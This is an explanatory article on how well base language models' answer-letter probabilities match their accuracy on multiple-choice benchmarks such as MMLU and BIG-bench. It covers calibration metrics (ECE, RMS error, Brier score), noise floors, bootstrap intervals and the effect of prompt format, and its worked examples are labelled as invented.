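# Calibration of Base Language Models on Multiple-Choice Knowledge Benchmarks

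## What it means for a base model to be calibrated on multiple-choice questions

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. When the text is an exam question with lettered options, the probabilities of the letters show how strongly the model favours each answer. The model is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often the answers are correct, so that about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% are right. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, often come close to this, although nobody trains them for it. Further training as a chat assistant often makes their calibration worse.

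### From the next token to an answer letter

A language model predicts tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. During training it does this at every position in a very large body of text, and an optimiser adjusts the model to give more probability to the tokens that actually came next. The optimiser minimises the log loss, also called cross-entropy, which *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) writes as the sum of −log p(x<sub>k</sub> | x<sub>&lt;k</sub>), where p is the probability the model gives each token based on the tokens before it.

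A base model has had only this training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe it as a model that has learned the distribution of language in a large text corpus. Developers usually then train it further to follow instructions, please human raters or reason at length. This produces a post-trained model, and all familiar chatbots are of this type. The distinction has become somewhat less clear, since *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists "mid-training" beside post-training as a newer way of adapting a next-token predictor to useful tasks. The label "base" on a download page is therefore weaker evidence of how a model was trained than it used to be.

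A base model continues text; it has no notion of being asked something. To get an answer out of it, the evaluator writes a text whose natural continuation is an answer. For example:

```
Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere?
(A) Oxygen
(B) Nitrogen
(C) Carbon dioxide
(D) Argon
Answer:
```

After "Answer:" the likeliest next token is a letter. The probability that the model gives to each letter at that point is its letter probability. Suppose a middling model produces these (invented) figures:

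| Option | Letter probability | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| A, oxygen | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| B, nitrogen | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| C, carbon dioxide | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| D, argon | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Sum | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The probabilities of the four letters sum to 0.90, which is the label mass. The model assigned the other 0.10 to tokens that are not answer labels, such as a line break or the beginning of the word "Nitrogen". Dividing each letter's probability by 0.90 gives the normalised figures in the last column. The top answer is B, which is correct, and the model's confidence in it is 60%.

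Measuring calibration requires a large benchmark because a single question can't show whether a model's probabilities are accurate. If the model gives an answer a 60% probability, that answer could be right or wrong without contradicting the forecast. We can test the forecast only by collecting many answers given that probability and checking whether about 60% of them are correct.

### MMLU and BIG-bench

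The most common benchmark in this work is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The test set has 14,079 questions, with at least 100 per subject, and another five per subject serve as solved examples to include in the prompt before the test question. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%, and expert accuracy is estimated at about 90%, partly by educated guess.

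They followed the procedure in the example above. Each prompt began with a line naming the subject and ended in "Answer: ". Few-shot prompts also included up to five solved questions, while zero-shot prompts included none. They then compared the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and took the most probable one as the model's answer.

BIG-bench has 204 tasks, contributed by 450 authors at 132 institutions, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, a news summary of the release, lists tasks such as finding a winning chess move, guessing a film title from emojis and playing a part in a mock trial, so not all of them are multiple choice. The tasks also vary greatly in size and form. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), the compilers of the popular subset BIG-Bench Hard dropped tasks that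 had fewer than 103 examples, had more than three subtasks, lacked a human baseline or were scored by something other than multiple choice or exact match. They also dropped tasks on which a model already beat the average human, which left 23. Whether a model is calibrated on BIG-bench therefore depends on which tasks the researchers chose and in what proportions they pooled them. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used all of the multiple-choice tasks.

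Although most people ask language models open questions, multiple-choice questions make calibration easier to measure, for two reasons. They can be scored against a key of correct letters, so no one has to judge whether a paragraph of prose is right. The whole answer is also a single token, so its probability can be read directly from the model's output. With an open question, the probability of an answer is spread over all the ways of phrasing it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the capital of France, to which a model might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence.

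Errors in the benchmark can distort measured calibration. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts recheck 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of the whole benchmark is faulty. Some questions are unclear, some have two correct options or none, and some have the wrong letter in the key. In virology, 57% of the checked questions had a fault. Such errors matter more for calibration than for a rough ranking of models. If a model puts 99% on the correct option and the key is wrong, its answer counts as a confident mistake, and enough of these will make a well-calibrated model look overconfident.

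### Calibration is not accuracy

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the definition in two strengths. Write f(X) for the list of probabilities that a model assigns to the options of question X, and Y for the correct option. The model is calibrated in the full sense if, for every list p and every option y,

P(Y = y | f(X) = p) = p<sub>y</sub>.

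A base model is fully calibrated on multiple-choice questions if each option is correct as often as the model's probabilities imply. For example, among all questions on which it assigns probabilities of (0.30, 0.60, 0.06, 0.04) to options A through D, A is correct 30% of the time and B 60%. Few questions receive exactly the same probabilities, so researchers generally use a weaker condition that covers only the top answer. Under this condition, among questions on which the model's confidence in its top answer is 60%, that answer is correct 60% of the time. To measure how far a model departs from this, researchers group questions of similar confidence into bins and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The result is called the expected calibration error (ECE).

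Kalai and colleagues explain calibration with the traditional comparison to weather forecasting, which they borrow from the statistician Philip Dawid. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. A forecaster in a town where it rains on 30% of days can achieve this by forecasting 30% every day.

A model can likewise be perfectly calibrated on MMLU without any knowledge. Suppose it assigns 25% to every option of every question. Over 1,000 questions, it makes 4,000 forecasts of 25%, and exactly 1,000 of them are correct because each question has one right answer among four options. The top answer is always a four-way tie. If the evaluator breaks ties by choosing A, and the correct answers are spread about equally across the four letters, accuracy is also about 25%, which matches the model's confidence in its top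 answer.

A model can be accurate but poorly calibrated. If it picks the correct option on 90% of questions but always with 60% confidence, it is underconfident by 30 percentage points. Two calibrated models with equal accuracy can also differ in usefulness. One might give 65% confidence on every question and be right on 65% of them. Another might give 95% confidence on half the questions and 35% on the other half, and be right at those rates, for the same overall accuracy. Only the second model's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check.

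### Why predicting text might produce calibration

Nothing in the training of a base model mentions calibration. The case for expecting it anyway starts from a property of the log loss, which charges the model −log q when the thing that happened had probability q. Suppose that on a certain kind of question the model's top answer is right 60% of the time. What confidence should it give in order to pay the least? Using natural logarithms, and lumping the other options together as "wrong":

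| Confidence | Loss when right | Loss when wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.673 |
| 70% | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.696 |
| 80% | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.778 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.984 |

A model that answers 60% of questions correctly but assigns 80% probability to its answers can lower its average loss from 0.778 to 0.673 by assigning 60% instead. Its loss rises on each question it gets right but falls by more on each one it gets wrong. Assigning 80% is even worse than assigning 50%. Splitting the remaining probability equally over the three other options adds the same constant, about 0.44, to each of these averages, so it doesn't change the comparison. The average loss is lowest at 60% because, for a true rate p and an assigned probability q, it equals −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), and setting the derivative with respect to q to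 zero gives q = p. A loss whose average is minimized by assigning the true probability is called a proper loss or proper scoring rule.

Minimising a proper loss does not always produce a calibrated model, as *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) points out. The true probabilities minimise the loss over all possible predictors, but training searches only the predictors that a given kind of model can express, and the one with the lowest loss among them may be miscalibrated. The paper's counterexample is logistic regression on two overlapping groups of points. The fitted curve has the lowest loss that logistic regression can reach but is badly calibrated, even though predicting 50% everywhere, which logistic regression can also express, would be perfectly calibrated.

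A predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs lowers its loss. Relabelling means replacing each probability value with another wherever it appears, such as changing every 80% to 60%. If the answers given 80% are right only 60% of the time, that change lowers the loss, but if they are right 80% of the time, any substitute raises it. A calibrated predictor can still be far from the best possible one. A large neural network could carry out a simple relabelling itself with a little extra computation, so if it has trained long enough to pick up easy gains, it should have picked up this one.

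Kalai and colleagues give a short version of the argument. They multiply all of the model's probabilities above some threshold by a factor s, then rescale the whole distribution to sum to one. The slope of the loss at s = 1 equals, up to sign, the gap between the probability the model assigns to that high-probability group and the group's true probability. If the gap is not zero, a small change in s in one direction reduces the loss, so training had not finished. As they acknowledge, this covers only a single threshold, and it is therefore a weaker condition than a low ECE.

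Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument to language models. A model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on 60% could lower its loss by shifting probability away from its top answer whenever it is in that state. They prove that a model is calibrated if and only if no shift of this kind would lower its loss, and they explicitly assume that training finds the shifts that are easy to learn. Because a language model writes one token at a time, it can make the shift on a long answer only if it can estimate its own confidence before it starts writing. This difficulty mostly disappears for lettered questions, where the first token is the whole answer and the next-token distribution already gives the confidence.

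Their experiments used open questions, in trivia and mathematics, because they regard multiple choice as a well-studied special case. Nearly all the base models they tested were well calibrated when answering directly. The most telling comparison was between three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers, still with log loss, were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each of many pairs and uses no proper loss. This is what one would expect if the loss produces the calibration. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, saw a similar contrast in letter probabilities. Instruction tuning worsened ECE in most model families, often by putting nearly all the probability on one letter.

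### What the argument does not guarantee

The training loss is averaged over all the training text, so a model can be calibrated on that text overall and still be miscalibrated on MMLU. Suppose one in a thousand of a model's 80% predictions is on an exam question, and those predictions are right only 60% of the time. If the rest are right 80.02% of the time, the model's 80% predictions are calibrated overall but 20 percentage points too high on exam questions. To fix this, the model would have to recognise exam questions and adjust its confidence on them separately.

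A model can easily tell text with four lettered options and the word "Answer:" from a novel. Nakkiran and colleagues defend the expectation of calibration by arguing, roughly, that the training text is so broad that a model behaves as if it had trained on the test, provided neither the questions nor the prompt are too unusual. They would not be surprised if calibration failed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. But Kadavath and colleagues had already found their models well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the prompt showed lettered options, so it is evidently hard to tell in advance what counts as too unusual.

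Log loss rewards a base model for predicting the next token in a text, whether or not the text is true. Kalai and colleagues note that large corpora contain many factual errors and that base models can reproduce them. If most web pages give the same wrong answer to a question, high confidence in that answer helps the model predict the text but worsens its calibration against the benchmark's answer key.

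The corrections also have to be learnable. Lowering 80% confidence to 60% is a simple rule, but a rule that applies only to questions about a particular econometric model is more complex and may reduce the loss too little for training to find it. A small or briefly trained network may miss even simple rules. GPT-3 was trained on next-token prediction like any other base model, yet when Hendrycks and colleagues first ran MMLU on it, its average confidence differed from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points.

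## From answer probabilities to a reliability curve and an error figure

Hendrycks and colleagues checked GPT-3's calibration by comparing its average confidence with its average accuracy. This check is quick, but errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a model can pass even if it is overconfident on half of the questions and underconfident on the other half. A reliability curve separates the two halves by grouping answers according to the probability the model gave them.

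To illustrate the calculation, suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. On 60 of them, its normalised letter probabilities are 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, and its top answer is right on 36. On the other 40, they are 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, and its top answer is right on 20.

### Drawing the curve

For each question the evaluator records the model's confidence p in its top answer and the outcome z, which is 1 if the top answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. The evaluator then sorts the questions into bins of similar confidence. For a bin b with n<sub>b</sub> questions,

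conf(b) = (1/n<sub>b</sub>) Σ p<sub>i</sub> and acc(b) = (1/n<sub>b</sub>) Σ z<sub>i</sub>,

where both sums run over the questions in the bin. The reliability curve plots acc(b) on the vertical axis against conf(b) on the horizontal axis. In the example, the group of 60 gives a point at (0.70, 0.60), which is 10 percentage points below the diagonal, and the group of 40 gives a point at (0.40, 0.50), which is 10 points above it. The model is overconfident on the questions where it is fairly sure and underconfident on the rest.

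Real models produce thousands of different confidences, so the bin boundaries have to be chosen. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), whose definitions are standard, divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width. Another method sorts the answers by confidence and cuts the list into groups of equal size. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) points out that neural networks tend to give high confidences, so one or two equal-width bins often hold most of the answers and largely determine the result. On four-option questions, the top answer can't have a normalised probability below 25%, so the lowest two of ten equal-width bins are always empty. Equal-count bins base every point on the same number of answers, but where confidences are sparse, one bin can cover a wide range and merge answers with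 very different confidences. When Nixon and colleagues tested an image classifier using between 10 and 50 bins, equal-count bins gave more stable rankings of correction methods.

### One set of answers, several error figures

In the ECE, each point's distance from the diagonal counts in proportion to the number of answers behind it:

ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub>/N) |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

where N is the total number of answers. For the example it is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.10.

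Without the absolute value, gaps in opposite directions offset each other. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a benchmark for the calibration of commercial models, reports this signed gap, the mean of p − z, alongside ECE because the sign of the gap distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence. In the example, mean confidence is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.58 and accuracy is 0.56, so the signed gap is 0.02. The model is only slightly overconfident on average, although its confidence is off by 10 points at both levels.

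Coarse bins cause the same cancellation in ECE. With all 100 questions in one bin, the ECE is 0.02. With two bins of 50, ten of the 0.70 questions fall in the lower bin, and the ECE is 0.08 if six of those ten are answered correctly. The ECE is 0.10 only when the bins keep the two groups apart.

Both of these measures use only the top answers. The model also made 300 other forecasts, one for each remaining option, and the all-options ECE includes them:

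| Probability given | Options | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 60 | 36 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| 0.40 | 40 | 20 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 120 | 20 | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| 0.10 | 180 | 24 | 0.133 | 0.033 |

The 24 correct options in the last row belong to the questions in the first group that the model got wrong. Weighting the gaps by the number of options gives (6 + 4 + 4 + 6)/400 = 0.05, half the top-answer ECE. If the top answer has 10 points too much probability, the other three options together have 10 points too little, or 3.3 points each, so the average gap over the four is 5 points. With k options and the remaining probability spread evenly, the all-options ECE is 2/k times the top-answer ECE. On a ten-option benchmark, it would be a fifth as large.

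The top-answer figure suits someone who will act on the model's answer, while the all-options figure is better for someone who needs the whole distribution. Nixon and colleagues give the example of a physician who cares about the second or third most likely diagnosis.

A published ECE of 0.05 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which predictions went into it and how the researchers binned them. Kadavath and colleagues draw their curves from all options but compute ECE from top answers, which they note makes the ECE larger. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) defines the error for several options as a sum over the options rather than an average, which would turn the 0.05 above into 0.20. Another variant computes the error for each class separately and then averages the results. With lettered questions the classes are the letters, so this variant can detect a model that gives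 too much probability to A and too little to D.

The choice can also change which method looks best. On ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, Nixon and colleagues corrected a classifier's confidences by replacing each one with the measured accuracy of its bin. Ordinary ECE fell from 0.067 to 0.015, but a class-by-class version fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. Minderer and colleagues found that the ranking of image models depended on the variant of ECE, although their main conclusions held under every variant.

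### Root-mean-square error and the Brier score

The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging them and takes the root at the end:

RMS = √( Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub>/N) (acc(b) − conf(b))² ).

In the example both gaps are 0.10, so the top-answer RMS error is also 0.10. When the gaps are uneven, RMS error is larger than ECE. If 90% of answers are off by 2 percentage points and 10% are off by 20, ECE is 0.038 and RMS error is 0.066. RMS error is therefore better for detecting a small group of badly misjudged answers.

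*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) notes that ECE can't exceed RMS error when both are computed from the same predictions and bins. Readers can use this to check published tables. For one instruction-tuned model on a multilingual version of MMLU, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists an ECE of 0.317 and an RMS error of 0.071. These two figures can't come from the same predictions, bins and weights, so neither is a check on the other.

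The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p<sub>i</sub> − z<sub>i</sub>)².

The Brier score for the example is 0.254, and lower is better. It also measures how well the model separates answers that are likely to be right from answers that are not. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image recognition, gives the Brier score as the square of the RMS calibration error plus a remainder called refinement, which is the average of acc(b)(1 − acc(b)). The split is exact when all answers in a bin have the same confidence. In the example, the squared calibration error is 0.010 and the refinement is 0.244.

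The model's Brier score would fall by 0.010 if it gave 0.60 instead of 0.70 and 0.50 instead of 0.40. Only better discrimination between questions could reduce the remaining 0.244. A model with the same accuracy that gives every top answer a probability of 0.56 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one question from another. Its Brier score is 0.56 × 0.44 = 0.246, which is better than the example model's 0.254. Distinguishing the two groups of questions lowers the example model's score by only about 0.002, while miscalibration raises it by 0.010.

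Because the Brier score combines these two qualities, it can't show by itself whether a model is calibrated. It also comes in several versions, and the one that sums squared errors over all four options gives 0.632 for the same answers.

### The noise floor

Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on a finite test. Luck moves the measured accuracy of each bin off the diagonal, and the absolute value counts every such deviation as error. The average size of the effect is simple to derive. In a bin of n questions on which the model's true accuracy is a, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(a(1 − a)/n). For a bell-shaped distribution, the average absolute deviation is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. Multiplying by the bin's weight n/N and adding up the bins gives

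expected ECE ≈ 0.8 × Σ √(n·a(1 − a)) / N.

The released MMLU test files contain 14,042 questions, slightly fewer than the original paper reports. Suppose a calibrated model's top answers fall into equal-count bins whose accuracies range from 30% to 99%. The table gives its approximate ECE from chance alone:

| Questions | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 14,042 | 0.8 points | 1.1 points |
| 2,000 | 2.0 points | 2.9 points |
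| 500 | 4.1 points | 5.8 points |

Even a perfectly calibrated model typically gets an ECE above zero on a finite set of questions. This floor grows with the square root of the number of bins and shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. A difference between ECEs of 1% and 2% may be real on the full MMLU, but on a 500-question sample a perfectly calibrated model would typically get an ECE of 4%.

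A larger test lowers the expected error of a perfectly calibrated model only if the number of answers in each bin also grows. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, prove that if bins keep getting narrower while the number of answers in each stays bounded, this error never falls to zero, however large the test. *AugMix* puts 100 predictions in each bin. With the accuracies assumed above, a perfectly calibrated model's ECE computed that way would stay near 3 points at any test size.

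Using fewer bins lowers the floor but allows more cancellation, so the measured ECE can be too high or too low. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found both overestimates and underestimates, depending on the number of samples and bins. Subtracting the floor from a measured ECE isn't a reliable correction, because random errors in accuracy roughly average out in bins far from the diagonal, leaving little to subtract.

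Squared errors are easier to correct because chance adds, on average, the variance of the bin's accuracy to each squared gap. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) builds its interval on a debiased estimate of this kind. When all answers in a bin share one confidence, the correction subtracts acc(b)(1 − acc(b))/(n<sub>b</sub> − 1) from the squared gap. In the 100-question example, this reduces the RMS error from 0.10 to about 0.07.

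Calibration error can also be estimated without bins. Relabelling a calibrated model's probabilities can't lower its loss, so Berta and colleagues measure calibration error as the reduction in loss from the best relabelling. They learn a relabelling on one part of the test and measure the reduction on the rest. An imperfect relabelling reduces the loss by too little, so this estimate tends to be too low, whereas binned ECE tends to be too high.

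Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues instead sort the answers by confidence and plot the running total of z − p, divided by N. The slope at any point shows the direction and size of the miscalibration there, and a calibrated model's line stays close to zero throughout. In the example, if the correct answers are evenly spread within each group, the line climbs to +0.04 over the 40 low-confidence questions and then falls to −0.02 over the other 60.

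### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on the particular questions in the test. The evaluator draws N questions at random from the N in the test, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They then recompute the result on this new sample and repeat the process, typically 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the recomputed values form a 95% interval. For the example's signed gap of 0.02, the interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.12. Because it includes zero, 100 questions are too few to tell whether the model is overconfident on average.

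The evaluator must draw whole questions rather than single options, because exactly one of a question's four options is correct and their outcomes therefore aren't independent. To compare two measures on the same test, the evaluator uses the same drawn questions for both and records the difference each time. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) did this for two ways of computing confidence, on 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The difference in ECE was clearly above zero in 11 of them. The other four came from one benchmark with a shared sample of only 466 questions.

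Each bootstrap resample adds sampling noise to the noise already in the data. For a perfectly calibrated model, the resampled ECEs therefore average about √2 times the noise floor, and the bootstrap interval will almost never reach zero. An interval that excludes zero is therefore not evidence of miscalibration.

A better test is to simulate a calibrated model. For each question, the evaluator randomly draws a right or wrong outcome, using the model's confidence as the probability of "right", and then computes the ECE of the simulated outcomes. Repeating this many times shows how large an ECE chance alone produces. With the confidences in the example, the simulated ECE averages about 0.05 and reaches 0.10 somewhat less than one time in ten. The example's ECE of 0.10 on 100 questions is therefore fairly weak evidence of miscalibration.

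### When a low ECE reveals little

Suppose a model gives 95% to its top answer on nearly every question and is right on 94% of them. Its ECE is 0.01, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. If the model is equally confident on a harder test but scores 60%, its ECE is 0.35. In both cases, ECE mostly reflects the model's accuracy. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns of this problem when accuracy is high, and Müller and colleagues describe the general case, in which confidences fall within a narrow range that happens to be near the average accuracy. The same problem occurs at low accuracy with a model that gives every option about 25%.

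Like the error figure, the curve can hide the problem, because, as Guo and colleagues note, a reliability diagram doesn't show how many answers are in each bin. If 13,000 of MMLU's questions fall into the top bin, the other points are based on the remaining thousand or so, but they fill most of the plot and look equally reliable. Müller and colleagues therefore label each bin with its count and shade the fuller bins darker. Any published curve with equal-width bins needs similar markings.

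It also helps to report a measure of discrimination such as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A model that has the same confidence in all its answers gets 0.5. The example model gets only 0.55, consistent with its small gain in refinement.

### Comparing models with different accuracy

ECE's dependence on accuracy matters most when researchers use ECE to rank models. If two models both give 90% confidence to every answer they choose, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 80%, their ECEs are 0.30 and 0.10, although they assign confidence in the same way. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, found this pattern across 40 comparisons, each between two models on one dataset. The correlation between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE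 was −0.67.

They propose accuracy-controlled evaluation, which they abbreviate to ACE (in older papers ACE usually means adaptive calibration error, a version of ECE with equal-count bins). It compares two models in three ways:

- Instance-aligned comparison keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
- Distribution-aligned comparison keeps every question but reweights one model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. If the accuracies are a<sub>A</sub> and a<sub>B</sub>, each right answer of model A gets the weight a<sub>B</sub>/a<sub>A</sub> and each wrong one (1 − a<sub>B</sub>)/(1 − a<sub>A</sub>).
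- Candidate-aligned comparison has both models judge the same pool of proposed answers.

Up to 53% of comparisons between small and large models reversed, depending on the setting. Across 120 comparisons by ECE, only 28% kept the same winner under all three methods. Reversals were much rarer when the models' accuracies differed by less than 10 points. Yang and colleagues recommend the distribution-aligned figure as the default, with the instance-aligned one as a check. Their experiments used confidence that models stated in words, judged with a true-or-false question or showed through repeated answers, not the letter probabilities of base models.

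Applying the method to base models calls for caution because they are often close to calibrated. Suppose model A always gives 90% and is right on 90 of 100 questions, while model B always gives 60% and is right on 60, all among the 90 that A got right. Both are perfectly calibrated. Reweighting A to B's accuracy leaves A with 90% confidence and 60% accuracy, an error of 0.30, while B's error stays at zero. The instance-aligned comparison keeps only the 60 questions that both got right and the 10 that both got wrong, so each model's accuracy is 86%. A's error is then 0.04 and B's is 0.26. The two methods rank the models in opposite order, and each assigns a large error to a perfectly calibrated model.

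This happens because calibration concerns how often answers are right, and both methods change that frequency before measuring calibration. They measure a different property, which is how models distribute confidence over right and wrong answers. The ordinary ECE is still the relevant figure for a claim that a base model's probabilities match its accuracy, provided the accuracy, bin counts and noise floor are reported with it.

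## Choosing the question format: Anthropic's tests on BIG-bench and MMLU

A model's calibration error also depends on how the prompt presents the answers. Kadavath and colleagues showed this at Anthropic in 2022. They write in their abstract that large models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions "when they are provided in the right format". Their largest model is small by current standards, and outsiders can't repeat the tests because Anthropic did not release the models. The study is still useful because it tested the same base models on the same questions in several formats, and only some of the formats gave good calibration.

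### The 2022 experiments

The study used four base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each was trained on 850 billion tokens of text, about 10% of it code. The questions came from all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, MMLU and three smaller tests: TruthfulQA, QuALITY (questions about long passages) and LogiQA (logical reasoning).

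Kadavath and colleagues used ten equal-count bins throughout, and their curves include every option, though their ECE figures do not. On a four-option test, at most one option per question can have a probability above 50%, so at most a quarter of all the probabilities lie in the right half of the plot. With ten equal-count bins, that half contains at most three points. Readers checking for overconfidence at 80% or 90% therefore have only two or three points to judge by, and the rest cluster at the lower left.

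The paper plots its multiple-choice results without giving the ECE values alongside, so readers can see the direction of each difference clearly but not its exact size.

### Letters against full answers

BIG-bench's default prompt lists the options without labels, and the model has to write out the whole of its chosen answer. Kadavath and colleagues mainly used a lettered prompt instead, which researchers at DeepMind had already used to test their model Gopher. Here is the atmosphere question from earlier in both layouts:

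```
Lettered format                    BIG-bench default

Question: Which gas makes up       Question: Which gas makes up
most of Earth's atmosphere?        most of Earth's atmosphere?
Choices:                           choice: Oxygen
 (A) Oxygen                        choice: Nitrogen
 (B) Nitrogen                      choice: Carbon dioxide
 (C) Carbon dioxide                choice: Argon
 (D) Argon                         Answer:
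Answer:
```

In the lettered format, the evaluator reads the probability of each label. (The space before the letter can matter, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares letters with and without it.) In the default format, the evaluator needs the probability of "Carbon dioxide" as a complete answer. Kadavath and colleagues found that the same models were less well calibrated in the default format.

They give two reasons but don't test them separately. One is that a letter is a single token, while a full answer usually takes several, and its probability is the product of theirs. Suppose a model has no preference between a 2-token option and a 20-token option, but has a 2% chance of departing from the exact wording at each token. The short option keeps 96% of its share of the probability and the long one keeps 67%. After normalisation, the short option has 59% instead of 50%, only because it is shorter.

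Evaluators often correct for length by taking the nth root of the probability of an n-token answer. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) describes this correction and another that divides by the answer's probability when the prompt leaves out the question. These scores can help rank the options, but they are not the model's probabilities. If two four-token options have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, their fourth roots are 0.97 and 0.56, which normalise to 63% and 37%. A model that is right on 90% of such questions would look underconfident by 27 points.

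The other reason is paraphrase, and it applies most strongly when the prompt hides the options altogether. The model then has no way to tell which wording the evaluator will score. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe how different names for the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability. Suppose a model is asked for the first US president and gives these (invented) figures:

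| Answer text | Probability | On the list of options |
|---|---|---|
| George Washington | 0.50 | yes |
| Washington | 0.20 | no |
| Thomas Jefferson | 0.25 | yes |
| John Adams | 0.05 | yes |

The model gives Washington a total probability of 70%. The evaluator scores only the listed wordings, so it divides 0.50 by 0.80 and records a confidence of 62.5%. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), this kind of competition can't change the top answer as long as the unlisted wordings have less total probability than the gap between the top two options. Here the unlisted wordings have 0.20 and the gap is 0.25, so the top answer can't change, but the recorded confidence is still 7.5 points too low.

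Some older evidence suggests that paraphrase harms calibration. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found that T5 was poorly calibrated over candidate answers and that phrasing each answer in several ways improved calibration.

BIG-bench's default prompt shows the options, so a model can copy their exact wording, and paraphrasing should hurt calibration less there. The number of tokens is therefore more likely to be the cause of the poorer calibration.

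### BIG-bench's own results

The researchers who built BIG-bench measured calibration before Anthropic did and reached a less favourable conclusion. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of BIG-bench's authors, summarises their finding that accuracy and calibration improved with scale but stayed poor in absolute terms. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) lists the models as Google's BIG-G (2 million to 137 billion parameters), a sparse version of BIG-G (51 million to 46 billion), PaLM (up to 540 billion) and OpenAI's GPT-3 (up to 175 billion). Kadavath and colleagues note that the BIG-bench calibration analysis counted only the top prediction for each question.

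Both studies found that larger models were better calibrated, but their results differ on how well calibrated the best models were. The question format probably explains part of the difference, since Anthropic's models were also less well calibrated with BIG-bench's default prompt. We can't tell from the published comparison how much of the remaining difference comes from the models and how much from the way calibration was measured.

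### Where letters work badly

A lettered prompt only helps a model that can connect a letter to the text beside it. To test this, Robinson and colleagues gave several models 100 science questions, with the four options in every possible order, and counted how often each model chose its most common answer, whatever its letter. A model that ignored the content would do so about 25% of the time. The base model GPT-3 was only about half as consistent as Codex and InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on code and on instructions, respectively. In one example, GPT-3 chose A both when A was pizza and when it was French beans.

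This also affected accuracy. On the full set of 500 questions, GPT-3 scored 41.4% with letters and 57.4% with the best method of scoring the answer text. Codex scored 83.0% with letters and 65.6% with text. Robinson and colleagues suspect that models learn to link labels to contents from code, because programs are full of lists and dictionaries. Anthropic's models were trained on a good deal of code, which may partly explain why letters worked well for them. But training on code is evidently not enough by itself, since a small model trained on it did hardly better than GPT-2.

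The kind of question matters too. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared lettered prompts with hidden-option prompts on 22 newer models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The average zero-shot accuracies include these:

| Benchmark | Letters | Answer text, options hidden |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 77.8% | 41.5% |
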